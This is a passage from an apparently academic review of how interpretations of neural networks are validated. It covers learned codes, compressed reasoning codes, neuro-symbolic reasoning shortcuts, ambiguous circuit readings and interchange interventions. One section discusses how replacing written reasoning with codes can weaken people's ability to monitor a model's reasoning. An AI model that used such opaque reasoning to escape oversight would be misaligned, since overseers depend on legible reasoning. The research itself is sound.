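The studies also differed in which codes they counted. Eaton and colleagues scored every code that had a usable heatmap, while Tamkin and colleagues, on ordinary text, reported codes they had selected for looking interpretable. A similar selection from Crafter would have produced an attractive list of codes for stone, grass, water and inventory numbers. Even in the network trained on the machine, Tamkin and colleagues found codes with no discernible pattern.

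### What to check

The two studies suggest four things to check before saying that a code stands for something.

A code is consistent if the thing it stands for is present whenever the code is active. Precision measures this directly if there are independent labels for that thing. Similarity between the examples that activate the code is a weaker substitute, because a code with two clear meanings can score badly and a code that tracks an irrelevant resemblance can score well.

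A small sample can miss a code's rarer uses. Suppose 95% of a code's activations are on months and 5% on something else. Someone who reads 20 random examples has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing only months. With 100 examples, the chance falls to 0.6%. The other 5% can matter because a selected code adds the same vector to the network's state every time, whatever it activates on. Rarely used codes deserve attention too. Eaton and colleagues concentrated on frequent codes, reasoning that codes absent from most pictures would do little to help interpret the agent. That is sensible for describing ordinary play, but a safety inspector might care most about a code that appears only right before the agent does something dangerous.

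High precision doesn't guarantee that each concept has only one code. Five codes could each activate on a different fifth of the mentions of football and on nothing else, and switching one off would leave the other four. One code may also represent several concepts. The network can still be interpretable in either case, but its codebook can't be read as a dictionary with one entry per meaning.

**Predicted effects.** Changing the code should have the predicted effect, as with the swap of Texas for California, and changing an unrelated code should not. The test can reveal more when the prediction is more exact. For example, "the next digit will follow the rules for state 18" is much easier to get wrong than "the text will mention games more often".

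How much each check matters depends on the claim. For example, if two states share a code and have the same possible continuations, the code is a poor label for either state but may be a very good one for what comes next.

### Stricter tests on language models

Later work applies more of these checks. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained codebooks on the internal states of four language models that were classifying film reviews, online comments and news stories. They measured each code's consistency by its label purity, the share of its words that come from its most common category, such as positive reviews. Purity was between 0.60 and 0.76 on the two-category tasks and between 0.35 and 0.47 on the news task, which has four categories. They compared these figures with 0.50 and 0.25, the values they expected if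 codes were unrelated to categories.

Those baselines are too low for codes with few words. If ten words fall into two equally common categories at random, the larger group will contain 6.2 of them on average, giving a purity of 0.62. A code with one word always has a purity of 1. Even a high score would only connect a code with a category. A code that appears mostly in positive reviews could stand for praise, a popular actor or a style of writing.

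Garg and colleagues also give an example of one word receiving different codes in different reviews. In a negative review, "entertainment" received code 137, and 91% of the words with that code came from negative reviews. In a positive review, it received code 73, and 97% of the words with that code came from positive reviews. This suggests that the codes capture more than the word itself.

To test a code's effect, they found the most influential word in each text, took its code, and removed that code's direction from the vector representing the whole text. They then measured how accurately a separate small classifier could predict the text's category from the edited vector. For RoBERTa on film reviews, accuracy fell from about 87% to 6%. Removing a different active code's direction lowered accuracy less in eight of the nine settings where they tried it, so the effect was usually specific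 to the chosen code.

A classifier choosing between positive and negative with no information would be right about half the time. To be right only 6% of the time, it must still be receiving information about the category, but reversed. The operation therefore seems to have pushed most reviews into the opposite category instead of deleting a concept. The effect varied widely, and for Llama 2 on news stories accuracy fell by only 1.6%. Since the researchers altered a vector and gave it to a separate classifier, the test doesn't show what the language model itself would have done.

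### Codes for reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Several groups have recently trained models to replace some or all of this text with shorter codes. People can monitor written reasoning by reading it, so it matters in practice whether the codes that replace it mean anything.

A model can produce intermediate steps and hardly use them. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examined a method that reasons in continuous vectors and found that disturbing the vectors had little effect on the reasoning that followed. Even a sensible-looking interpretation of those vectors would have described something the model hardly used.

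*Token Assorted* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a list of 1,024 codes, each replacing 16 tokens (words or pieces of words) of written reasoning. Su and colleagues measured the accuracy and length of the model's answers. To understand why the method helped, they examined two questions and found that the model attended more to numbers and to words such as "earns". Attention to words in the question doesn't show what the codes mean. A decoder can turn the codes back into text, which Su and colleagues offer as a response to worries about opaque reasoning. But the decoder also receives the question, so the same code can produce different text for different questions.

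*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* uses 10,000 codes and a decoder that doesn't see the question, so any details specific to a problem have to come from the codes. In one problem, Eliza earns $10 an hour for 40 hours and 1.2 times that rate for 5 more. The decoded text includes 40 × 10 = 400 and 5 × 12 = 60, which is good evidence that the codes carry the calculation. But it also renames Eliza "Ethan" and mentions "extra comic pays". In another example, metres become miles. The paper calls such errors inconsequential. They don't affect the arithmetic, but they would matter to someone reading the text to learn who or what the model was reasoning about.

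During training, the same system also rewards codes whose decoded text leads another model to the right answer. That model is also given the original question, so it may sometimes answer correctly despite the text. The reward applies to a whole sequence of codes, typically about six for a school arithmetic problem. A sequence can be decodable even if none of its codes keeps the same meaning across problems.

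Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, gave models 64 new symbols with no initial meaning and trained them to write a short string of these before answering. Trained this way, Qwen3-8B solved 90.6% of the problems in a mathematics test. The figure fell to 82.8% when the researchers shuffled the symbols and to 84.6% when they cut the string off after 32 symbols. The model evidently makes some use of the symbols and their order, though it can still solve most of the problems with a shuffled string.

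The model uses a few symbols very often and many rarely, roughly following a power law, as words do in natural languages. Ramji and colleagues take this as a sign that it has learned meaningful concepts. But typing at random, including the space bar, also produces "words" whose frequencies roughly follow a power law. The effect of shuffling doesn't establish meaning either, since the order of the digits in a phone number matters although no digit stands for anything. A more direct test would propose a meaning for one symbol based on some problems, then replace that symbol with another in new problems. If the symbol stood for "subtract", for example, the replacement should cause errors mainly in problems that need subtraction.

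## Whether a symbol means what its label says

The codes discussed so far had no names until researchers looked at what activated them. In a neuro-symbolic model, an engineer first names the symbols, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", then writes rules that use them and trains a neural network to supply their values. The model can then explain a decision in ordinary words, such as "stop, because there is a red light". This explanation is true only if the network activates "red light" for red lights.

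### Named symbols and fixed rules

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys models in which a neural network turns an input, such as a dashcam image, into probabilities for a list of symbols, and fixed logical rules turn the symbols into an answer. The training data usually contain only inputs and correct answers, because labelling every symbol in every image is expensive.

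In a common design, the probability of an answer is the total probability of the symbol combinations that lead to it under the rules. Training pushes the probability of the correct answer towards 1. If two images show digits that add to 6, the network can therefore get a perfect score by putting all its probability on 2 and 4, on 1 and 5, or on 3 and 3.

A reasoning shortcut is a case where a model gets the right answers with symbols whose meanings differ from the intended ones. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, define it formally. Let *p*(C | X) be the probabilities that the network gives to the symbols C for an input X, and let *p*\*(G | X) be the probabilities of the true concepts G. The network has learned a shortcut if it meets two conditions:

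- It gives the correct answers in the training data the highest likelihood that any network of its kind could give them.
- *p*(C | X) does not match *p*\*(G | X).

The first condition separates a shortcut from an ordinary mistake. More training on the same data can't remove a shortcut, because the score is already as good as it can be.

### Three digits and two sums

Suppose a network sees images of three kinds of handwritten digit, A, B and C, and processes each image separately. The training data contain only two kinds of pair, with the answers A + B = 6 and B + C = 9. The intended reading is A = 2, B = 4 and C = 5, but 1, 5 and 4 fit just as well. For any *a* from 0 to 6, the network can assign *a* to A, 6 − *a* to B and 3 + *a* to C, and both sums will be correct. That gives seven readings, and the six unintended ones are shortcuts. More images of the same two pairs would not rule out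 any of them.

Testing a new pair can expose the difference. A + C should be 7, but a network that has learned A = 1, B = 5 and C = 4 will answer 5. Adding A + A = 4 to the training data removes the problem, because A must then be 2, which determines B and C.

Marconato and colleagues review a proof that, given enough data, a network that processes each image separately will learn the right symbols if pairing each symbol with itself produces a different answer for each symbol. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. XOR doesn't, because 0 XOR 0 and 1 XOR 1 are both 0. A network can therefore compute XOR perfectly while labeling every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0.

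Processing the images separately can prevent shortcuts. A network that receives both images at once could, for example, report the digits in the wrong order without changing the sum. In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained three types of neuro-symbolic model on every possible pair of digits and kept 30 nearly perfect networks of each type. Between 83% and 100% of them had learned shortcuts. When the networks had to process each digit separately, none of them learned shortcuts.

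But separate processing wasn't enough when some pairs of digits were missing from the training data. Another experiment trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The researchers used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and here runs from 0 to 100. The three types of model scored between 85 and 99 on the sums and below 1 on the digits, so they got most sums right while misidentifying almost every digit. A high score on the sums for new images is therefore little evidence that the symbols mean what their labels say if those images contain only the combinations used in training.

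### Pedestrians and red lights

In the best-known example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that activates "red light" for either one will make the car stop at the right times, but the stated reason will be false when only a pedestrian is in view. Training on every possible combination of lights and pedestrians would not expose the error, because the rule treats the two symbols identically.

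The number of possible confusions grows quickly. Suppose the car has three yes-or-no symbols, for green lights, red lights and pedestrians, and may go only if there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. It may then go in one of the eight combinations and must stop in the other seven. A sufficiently flexible network could represent each of those seven situations by any of the seven stop combinations, which gives 7⁷ = 823,543 possible readings that all produce the right decisions, though only one is intended.

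Mislabeled symbols don't matter to someone who needs only correct decisions under the original rule, but they cause problems when people rely on the explanation or use the symbols elsewhere. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing the same network in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. If the network reports pedestrians as red lights, the ambulance may drive at them. Formal verification wouldn't necessarily catch this error. A solver could prove that a car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is on without proving that the symbol comes on for pedestrians.

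The same researchers trained a model on real driving scenes, with 21 symbols and four possible actions. It scored 71.4 on the actions but 39.4 on the symbols. Shortcuts probably don't account for all of the low symbol score, since a network trained directly on symbol labels reached only 60.3. The gap of about 21 points between the two symbol scores is a better estimate of how much training on actions alone lowered the model's score.

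### Checking a task for shortcuts

An engineer can look for possible shortcuts before training the network. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) treats the meanings of the network's outputs as unknowns that must fit the rules and the training answers. The task is free of shortcuts if only the intended meanings fit.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a task has no shortcuts is coNP-complete. If a task has a shortcut, anyone can confirm it by checking a second reading, such as 1, 5, 4, against the sums. Certifying that a task has none requires ruling out every alternative, and no known method does this quickly for all tasks. Takemura and colleagues show how to turn any logical formula into a task that has one shortcut for each way of making the formula true. A fast general method for certifying tasks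 could therefore also quickly prove that formulas have no solution, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. Counting the shortcuts is at least as hard.

This result covers the worst case, and particular tasks may be easy. The checker that Takemura and colleagues built took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks. For two digit tasks, it showed that no shortcuts remained if each symbol had to have a different meaning. For two driving tasks, it found 10,000 shortcuts even with that requirement, which was the limit it was given. The researchers used only a handful of artificial scenes for the driving tasks, so a full training set might leave fewer shortcuts. Still, finding 10,000 shortcuts quickly doesn't show that the checker could quickly confirm that a realistic driving task had none.

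A check that needs less computation would be to swap each pair of symbols, but it can miss shortcuts. Suppose three images stand for 0, 1 and 2, and the only rule is that each is one more than the image before, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two symbols breaks the rule, but shifting all three to 1, 2, 0 satisfies it.

A successful certificate concerns the task, so it guarantees the right symbols only for a network that fits the training answers, and only within the kinds of reading that the check covered. A network may still learn the intended meanings from a task that permits shortcuts. Finding out what a particular network has learned requires some inputs with known symbols, or at least several networks trained on the same task. If equally accurate networks disagree about the symbols, the task doesn't determine what the symbols mean, but networks that agree may all have learned the same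 shortcut.

### Remedies and their costs

**Labels for some concepts.** The most direct remedy is to tell the network the correct symbols for some inputs. In the three-digit example, a label for A is enough. If there are *n* possible readings and each label can take *r* values, Takemura and colleagues show that identifying the right reading takes at least log*ᵣ*(*n*) labels, rounded up, and can take many more. Their repair procedure, which fixed one symbol at a time, needed to fix only one or two symbols in each digit task but all 21 in one of the driving tasks.

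Labels don't always work well in practice. On the real driving scenes, they raised the symbol score from 39.4 to 60.5, but the score for actions fell from 71.4 to 68.2. They didn't help with left turns because annotators had often marked the relevant concepts as absent. A large pretrained model could supply labels more cheaply, though Marconato and colleagues warn that such models also misidentify basic visual concepts. A flexible network may also get the labelled combinations of symbols right and still use shortcuts for the rest.

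**Training on several tasks that share concepts** can eliminate shortcuts that a single task allows, because a reading has to satisfy all the tasks at once. If the network must also predict that A × B = 8 and B × C = 20, only 2, 4, 5 fits. Asking whether A is smaller than B would help less, because 0, 6, 3 and 1, 5, 4 would still fit. In the 2023 experiments, models that learned only addition from a few pairs scored about 0 on the digits, those that learned only multiplication scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored between 98 and 99.8. This method requires a second set of answers, and for driving it isn't obvious which extra task would separate all the symbols.

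**Prototypes.** *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) uses a few labelled examples as anchors. The network turns each image into a vector, averages the vectors of each concept's labelled examples, and assigns new images to concepts by their distance from these averages. With one labelled example per concept, the score for concepts rose from 4 to 96 on the task with only even or only odd pairs, and from 25 to 94 on a visual logic task. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) also uses one example per concept, but keeps the same training objective across tasks.

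Andolfi and Giunchiglia's guarantee assumes that images of the same concept form a separate cluster. This is plausible for handwritten digits but less so for street scenes, where one image may contain a pedestrian, a red light and many other objects. They report improvements on real driving data, but according to the 2026 survey, neither prototypes nor concept labels remove every shortcut there.

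Some remedies change the model or its training and need no extra labels. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each network output to one logical statement, and reports far fewer shortcuts on variants of the digit tasks. Another approach requires the model to redraw its input from the symbols. This discourages it from using one symbol for two different digits, but doesn't prevent it from using the wrong symbol consistently. A network that has learned to label A, B and C as 1, 5 and 4 can still redraw them, because each has its own symbol.

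Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts*, accept that some shortcuts will remain and try to warn the user by lowering the model's confidence in the affected symbols. They train several networks to give the right answers while encouraging them to assign symbols differently, then average the results. One network might label both pedestrians and red lights "red light", and another might label both "pedestrian". The average is then split between the two symbols, but confidence stays high for green lights, on which the networks agree.

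The average has to preserve which symbols go together. Suppose half the networks have learned 2, 4, 5 and the other half 1, 5, 4. For the pair A and B, the average should give 2 and 4 together a probability of one half, and 1 and 5 together a probability of one half. A model that recorded only the separate probabilities for each digit would give 2 and 5 together a probability of one quarter, although they add up to 7 rather than 6.

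This method doesn't correct any meanings, and it requires training perhaps five to ten networks. It can save labeling effort by showing which symbols most need labels. But low confidence is more informative than high confidence, because networks that happen to share a shortcut will all give wrong answers with high confidence.

### Symbols with no intended meaning

All these tests compare a symbol with a meaning that someone chose for it, but codes discovered without labels have no such meaning. If code 17 responds to both pedestrians and red lights, there is no error until someone labels it "red light", and then the error is in the label. Whether the code responds consistently to anything and whether it behaves as its label implies are separate questions.

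Researchers sometimes train a model with unnamed symbols and name them afterwards by matching them to labelled examples. This works if the model has learned the right distinctions under different names. Renaming the symbols to 2, 4 and 5 repairs the reading 1, 5, 4, but no renaming can repair 3, 3, 6, because that reading gives A and B the same symbol.

Models that learn their rules as well as their symbols have a further problem, because errors in one can compensate for errors in the other. Suppose a model must learn whether the sum of two digits is odd from training pairs that never have an even digit followed by an odd one. It could represent even digits by 0 and odd digits by 1, then subtract the second symbol from the first. This gives the right answer for every training pair, but −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one. The symbols are correct but the rule is wrong, so labelling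 the symbols would not reveal the error. Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels can produce accurate symbols in such models without recovering the correct rules.

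## Whether a gate has only one correct reading

A gate seems harder to mislabel than a symbol, because its truth table lists everything it does. But a truth table consists of 0s and 1s, while an electronic device has only voltages, and someone has to decide which voltage counts as 1. Consider a device whose output is high only when both of its inputs are high:

| Inputs | Output | If high counts as 1 | If low counts as 1 |
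|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high, low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The device is an AND gate if high counts as 1 and an OR gate if low counts as 1. This follows from De Morgan's laws, by which NOT (*a* AND *b*) equals (NOT *a*) OR (NOT *b*). *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, by Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, argues that a physical system's behaviour usually leaves open which function it computes, and advises caution about saying what function a neural system computes.

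Labelling each wire separately gives more readings. Three wires allow 2³ = 8 labellings, and each makes the device a different gate, including AND, OR, their opposites NAND and NOR, and gates such as "*a* but not *b*". An XOR gate has only two readings under relabelling, XOR and its opposite, XNOR, which outputs 1 when the inputs are the same.

In a model trained on patient data, the data fix the meaning of the input and output labels. A 1 on the "diabetic" input means that the patient has diabetes, and a 1 on the output means high risk. The data don't fix the labels on the wires in between. Suppose the model computes (diabetic AND over sixty) OR smoker. Inverting the label on the wire between the two gates turns the AND into a NAND, and the last gate now outputs 1 if that wire is 0 or the patient smokes. Both descriptions give the same output for every patient and assign the same job to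 each gate, so this ambiguity is fairly harmless. It would matter more if two readings gave different accounts of the steps the model takes.

### Counting the readings of a tiny network

Researchers have more room to disagree about an ordinary neural network, because nobody has specified which neurons act as gates. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* examines whether explanations of such networks are identifiable, a term borrowed from statistics. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that passes the tests researchers have chosen.

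The main example is a network trained to compute XOR, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. It is small enough for a computer to try every possibility. The researchers first looked for circuits, which they define as subsets of the neurons and connections that link the inputs to the output. They ran each circuit without the rest of the network and measured its circuit error, the share of inputs for which its output differed from the full network's. They found 85 perfect circuits, meaning those with zero error.

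They then tried to read each perfect circuit as logic, one layer at a time. For each neuron, they looked for a cut-off that divides its activity into 0s and 1s that match the output of some logic gate applied to its inputs. When more than one choice worked, they counted each as a separate reading, unless the choices differed only by swapping 0 and 1. The perfect circuits had 535.8 readings each on average, or 45,543 in total.

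They also list all 24 readings of one circuit, from another network trained on XOR, which helps explain such large numbers. One neuron in the first layer was most active when both inputs were 0, less active when one input was 1, and least active when both were 1. With a cut-off of 0.321, it is a NOR gate, which outputs 1 only when neither input is 1. With a cut-off of −0.003, it is a NAND gate, which outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1. The neuron's activity may be best described as a rough count of the inputs that are 1, but the search allowed only yes-or-no values.

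Other readings on the list differ only over combinations of values that never occur. In one reading, the output neuron inverts its first input and ignores its second. In another, it outputs 1 only when its first input is 0 and its second is 1. These gates disagree only if both inputs are 0, which never happens in this circuit. Counting readings as the same when they give every neuron the same value for every input to the network reduces the 24 readings to six. The totals may therefore exaggerate the disagreement considerably, but six is still a lot for a circuit of five neurons.

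### Swapping values between two runs

Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it inside the network. One algorithm for XOR checks whether at least one input is 1 (OR) and whether the inputs are not both 1 (NAND), then combines the two results with AND. To test whether a neuron holds the NAND result, researchers use an interchange intervention. They run the network on a source input and record the neuron's value. Then they run it on a base input, replacing the neuron's value with the recorded one. They make the same swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

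Suppose the base is (1, 1) and the source is (0, 0). The XOR of each is 0, so the network normally outputs 0 for both. In the algorithm, the base gives OR = 1 and NAND = 0, while the source gives NAND = 1. Copying that 1 into the base run changes the last step to 1 AND 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. If the neuron holds the NAND step, copying its value from the source run into the base run should make the network output 1 too. A wrong explanation would be unlikely to predict this by luck.

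Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With two yes-or-no inputs, there are four possible bases and four possible sources, so each step has 16 swaps. If 15 of them match, the accuracy is 93.75%. Tamkin and colleagues followed the same principle when they swapped codes in the network with 100 states.

In the network with 85 perfect circuits, the researchers tested only two algorithms for XOR. They assigned the steps of each algorithm to different groups of neurons and kept the mappings with 100% accuracy. After they discarded any mapping already contained in a broader one, 159 perfect minimal mappings remained, including some for each algorithm. So even 100% accuracy was not enough to determine which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried it out.

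The competing explanations are sometimes very similar. In the network that had the circuit with 24 readings, four of 56 possible formulas for XOR passed the test. These four form two pairs, each equivalent under De Morgan's laws, and one pair differs from the other only by a redundant check. Either of two neurons could also serve as the OR step, which suggests that the network holds the same information twice.

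### Larger networks and more tasks

The researchers repeated the experiment with different gates and network sizes. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. The search also skipped circuits that kept more than 70% of the network, so it undercounted the circuit readings. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

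Adding noise to the training inputs didn't solve the problem. It reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of readings from 107,000 to 285,000.

When the researchers trained networks of a fixed size to compute more gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as the number of gates rose from one to four, then did not change significantly. The additional gates probably left fewer spare neurons that could support an alternative explanation. Large models perform many tasks, so they may benefit from the same effect, but they also have vastly more neurons.

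Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but the researchers were able to search part of a bigger network exhaustively. They trained it to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, using two layers of 128 neurons followed by three layers of three neurons each. The computation has to pass through only three values on its way to the output, so they could search everything after that point, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier part can continue into any of these, so the whole network has either at least 3,209 valid circuits or none. This result doesn't show how many different algorithms the circuits represent.

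### When the mapping does the work

The mappings in the XOR experiment assign each step of an algorithm to a group of neurons. But networks often spread one piece of information over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search, a popular method, therefore learns a rotation of the network's internal state, swaps values along the new axes, and rotates the result back. A rotation is linear, so it can mix neurons only by adding and subtracting multiples of their values.

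Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if researchers allow any reversible mapping, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
- Different inputs always produce different internal states, at every layer.
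- At every layer, there are states that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the steps of the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

In the proof, the mapping acts as a lookup table. No two inputs share an internal state, so each state identifies its input, and the mapping can translate the state into a new list of numbers, each of which also identifies the whole input. When researchers copy one of these numbers from the source run into the base run, the altered list identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out what the algorithm would output after the same swap. The mapping then translates the altered list back into a state from which the network gives that output. The third assumption guarantees that such a state exists. The mapping never runs out of unused states,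 because the network's values are real numbers and there are infinitely more of those than inputs.

The network therefore passes every test, but only because the mapping itself performs the algorithm's computation. A rival algorithm with entirely different steps could also get a perfect score.

The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such mappings. They gave language models from the Pythia family sentences like "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The proposed algorithm has one inner step, which records whether the giver's name came first or second. With a flexible mapping, interchange intervention accuracy was 100% for untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. These models couldn't do the task, so they didn't even meet the theorem's last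 assumption.

In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer mapping came close to a perfect score at every stage of training. A linear mapping came close only once the model was fully trained, and its score roughly followed the model's progress on the task. This makes the linear score look more informative, though they admit they can't justify that intuition formally. The linear mapping also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have been learning some of the task too.

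The choice of mapping can also change where a step seems to take place. Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects and report whether both pairs matched or both differed. With linear mappings, the comparisons became much harder to find at the third layer, but with flexible ones they were easy to find at every layer. The most flexible mapping scored over 80% even on a random network, though guessing could score about 50% because the task has only two possible answers.

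Sutter and colleagues favour a linear mapping when there is reason to think that the model stores the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, a linear mapping may miss information that is there, and an unrestricted one will let researchers find whatever they look for. They would have to trade the mapping's accuracy against its complexity, and nobody has a principled way to set the balance. Testing the mapping on new data is at least a partial safeguard. In the experiment with names, the flexible mapping failed when the test sentences used names that were not in its training data.

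### Interventions that open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argues that even linear mappings can mislead. Its simplest example is a network that copies its input, *x*. The three hidden neurons have the values *x*, 0 and *x*. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, and the first neuron has no effect. The input therefore reaches the output through the third neuron.

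Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third neuron's value from source to base changes the output to 5, as it should. But researchers could also make the swap along a diagonal direction that weights the first two neurons equally. The source lies further along this diagonal than the base only because its first neuron has a larger value. Moving the base state to the same position along the diagonal changes both neurons, so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

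This swap passes the test perfectly, but the second neuron is always 0 when the network runs normally, and the output never depends on the first. The intervention has therefore carried the information along a path that the network doesn't use.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, using the same kind of sentence about Mary and John. They measured how much a swap reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one, in log-odds. Swapping activity along one direction inside a layer removed 46.7% of the lead, although swapping the layer's entire activity slightly increased it. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect later layers, the effect fell to 13.5%. For a direction they found in the residual stream, the main channel that carries information between layers, the effect fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect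 above 100% means that the wrong name took the lead on average.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, deny that such directions are illusions. They consider these directions a normal result of how networks spread information across neurons, and argue that the check for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, they applied the check to the third neuron, which is the real route. After they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the swap gave 1.8 instead of 5.

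That figure depends on leaving the rest of the direction at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues define a swap along a direction of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. But the same rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading diagonal, so the check can't identify the real route in this network under either convention. This supports Wu and colleagues' doubts about the check, though not their exact example.

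Wu and colleagues also note that the suspicious direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of swaps, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that this measure is too strict because several parts of a model often contribute to the same task. Three parts that each removed half of the original answer's lead would together change the answer. Makelov and colleagues had also used a single pair of facts to search for a direction that swapped one fact for the other. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for that pair, and that the search needs many training examples and a separate test set.

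The dispute is partly about how to divide the network into parts, because a claim about which route a model uses depends on that division. Makelov and colleagues concede that in the copying network, rotating the axes could make the diagonal the real route and the other directions the unused ones. For real models, they rely on evidence that different components do different jobs, which makes it unnatural to mix them. They recommend searching in the residual stream and looking for evidence beyond a change in the final output.

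### Whether one reading is necessary

Perhaps a model doesn't need a single correct reading. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* considers a pragmatic view, on which several explanations are acceptable if each lets people predict and control the model's behaviour. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. But the pragmatic view works only if the readings give the same predictions about whatever the user plans to do. Two readings of the XOR network may predict the same outputs but different effects from removing a neuron. The section "Whether validation needs an agreed measure" covers the larger question of whether usefulness is a good enough standard.

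Preferring the simplest explanation would leave fewer candidates, but in the XOR experiments it did not leave only one. The researchers also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test and requiring evidence that the parts it leaves out make no difference.

All these counts come from very small networks, and large language models have a different design and far richer training. The researchers accept that the problem might not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who believes it doesn't should explain why, which seems fair. The results show that a network can score perfectly on these tests and still have many readings, though they don't show how many a large model has.

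### What remains open in a network of gates

Building a network from gates removes some of this ambiguity. The wires carry only 0 or 1, so nobody has to choose a cut-off, and the same unit can't be a NAND at one cut-off and a NOR at another. Nobody has to search for a circuit inside the network either, because the whole network is a circuit. It is still uncertain what the gates' outputs mean and how the gates combine into larger steps.

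Suppose a medical model flags a patient only if they have a fever, a cough and recent travel. With two-input gates, it has to combine two of these first, and its answer for every patient is the same whichever two it chooses. If it combines fever and cough, someone may name the result "respiratory infection" and conclude that the model has learned the concept. But in Petersen and colleagues' original design the wiring is random, so the pairing may be unrelated to the task. A reader could equally treat both gates as one step, a three-way AND, with no intermediate concept.

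The choice is harder in a network with thousands of gates, where someone has to decide which gates together form a "loop detector". It is harder still if two groups of gates compute the same thing, because removing one may change nothing, and an explanation that names only one will be incomplete.

Sutter and colleagues' proof does not apply directly to a layer of gates, because it needs real-valued states and a layer of gates has only finitely many states. But the mapping can still be too powerful. If someone claims that a complicated function of 5,000 gates represents a loop, the function, rather than the gates, may be detecting the loop. A claim about a single gate carries much less of this risk, because the mapping only reads a 0 or a 1.

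Input combinations that never occur can also make a correct reading fail a test, even when every gate is known. Suppose an XOR gate has the inputs "under eighteen" and "over sixty-five". No patient is both, so the gate always gives the same output as an OR gate, and "outside working age" is a correct reading for every patient. An interchange intervention might use a 70-year-old as the base and copy in the value of "under eighteen" from a 10-year-old source, which sets both inputs to 1. Under the reading, the output should be 1, but the XOR gate outputs 0. The reading therefore fails on a combination of inputs that no patient could have.

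## Tests with people

People may be unable to use an interpretation of a gate or code even when it is correct. Researchers test this by giving people tasks with known right answers. The choice of task matters because someone who can do one task with a model may fail at another.

### Five tasks

Suppose a model uses the rule "(diabetic AND over sixty) OR smoker" to flag high-risk patients. In forward simulation, participants would see this rule and a patient's details, then predict whether the model flags the patient. Those who succeed can apply the rule to cases like those in the test, but they may have learned nothing general, as with a lookup table.

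Another task is to verify a proposed answer, which is closer to an auditor's job. If half the proposed answers are wrong, the task also shows whether people tend to accept whatever they see.

Researchers can also ask participants whether changing an input would change the output. For example, the model still flags a diabetic seventy-year-old who gives up smoking. To predict this, participants need to know which inputs matter for that patient. A patient who wants to get a different decision needs the same information.

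Codes and neurons have no stated rule for what they respond to, so researchers use tasks based on examples. Participants might see some inputs that activate a unit and some that don't, then choose which of two new inputs activates it. Success shows that the examples share a pattern people can recognise in new cases, but people may not be able to put the pattern into words, and it may not cover everything the unit responds to.

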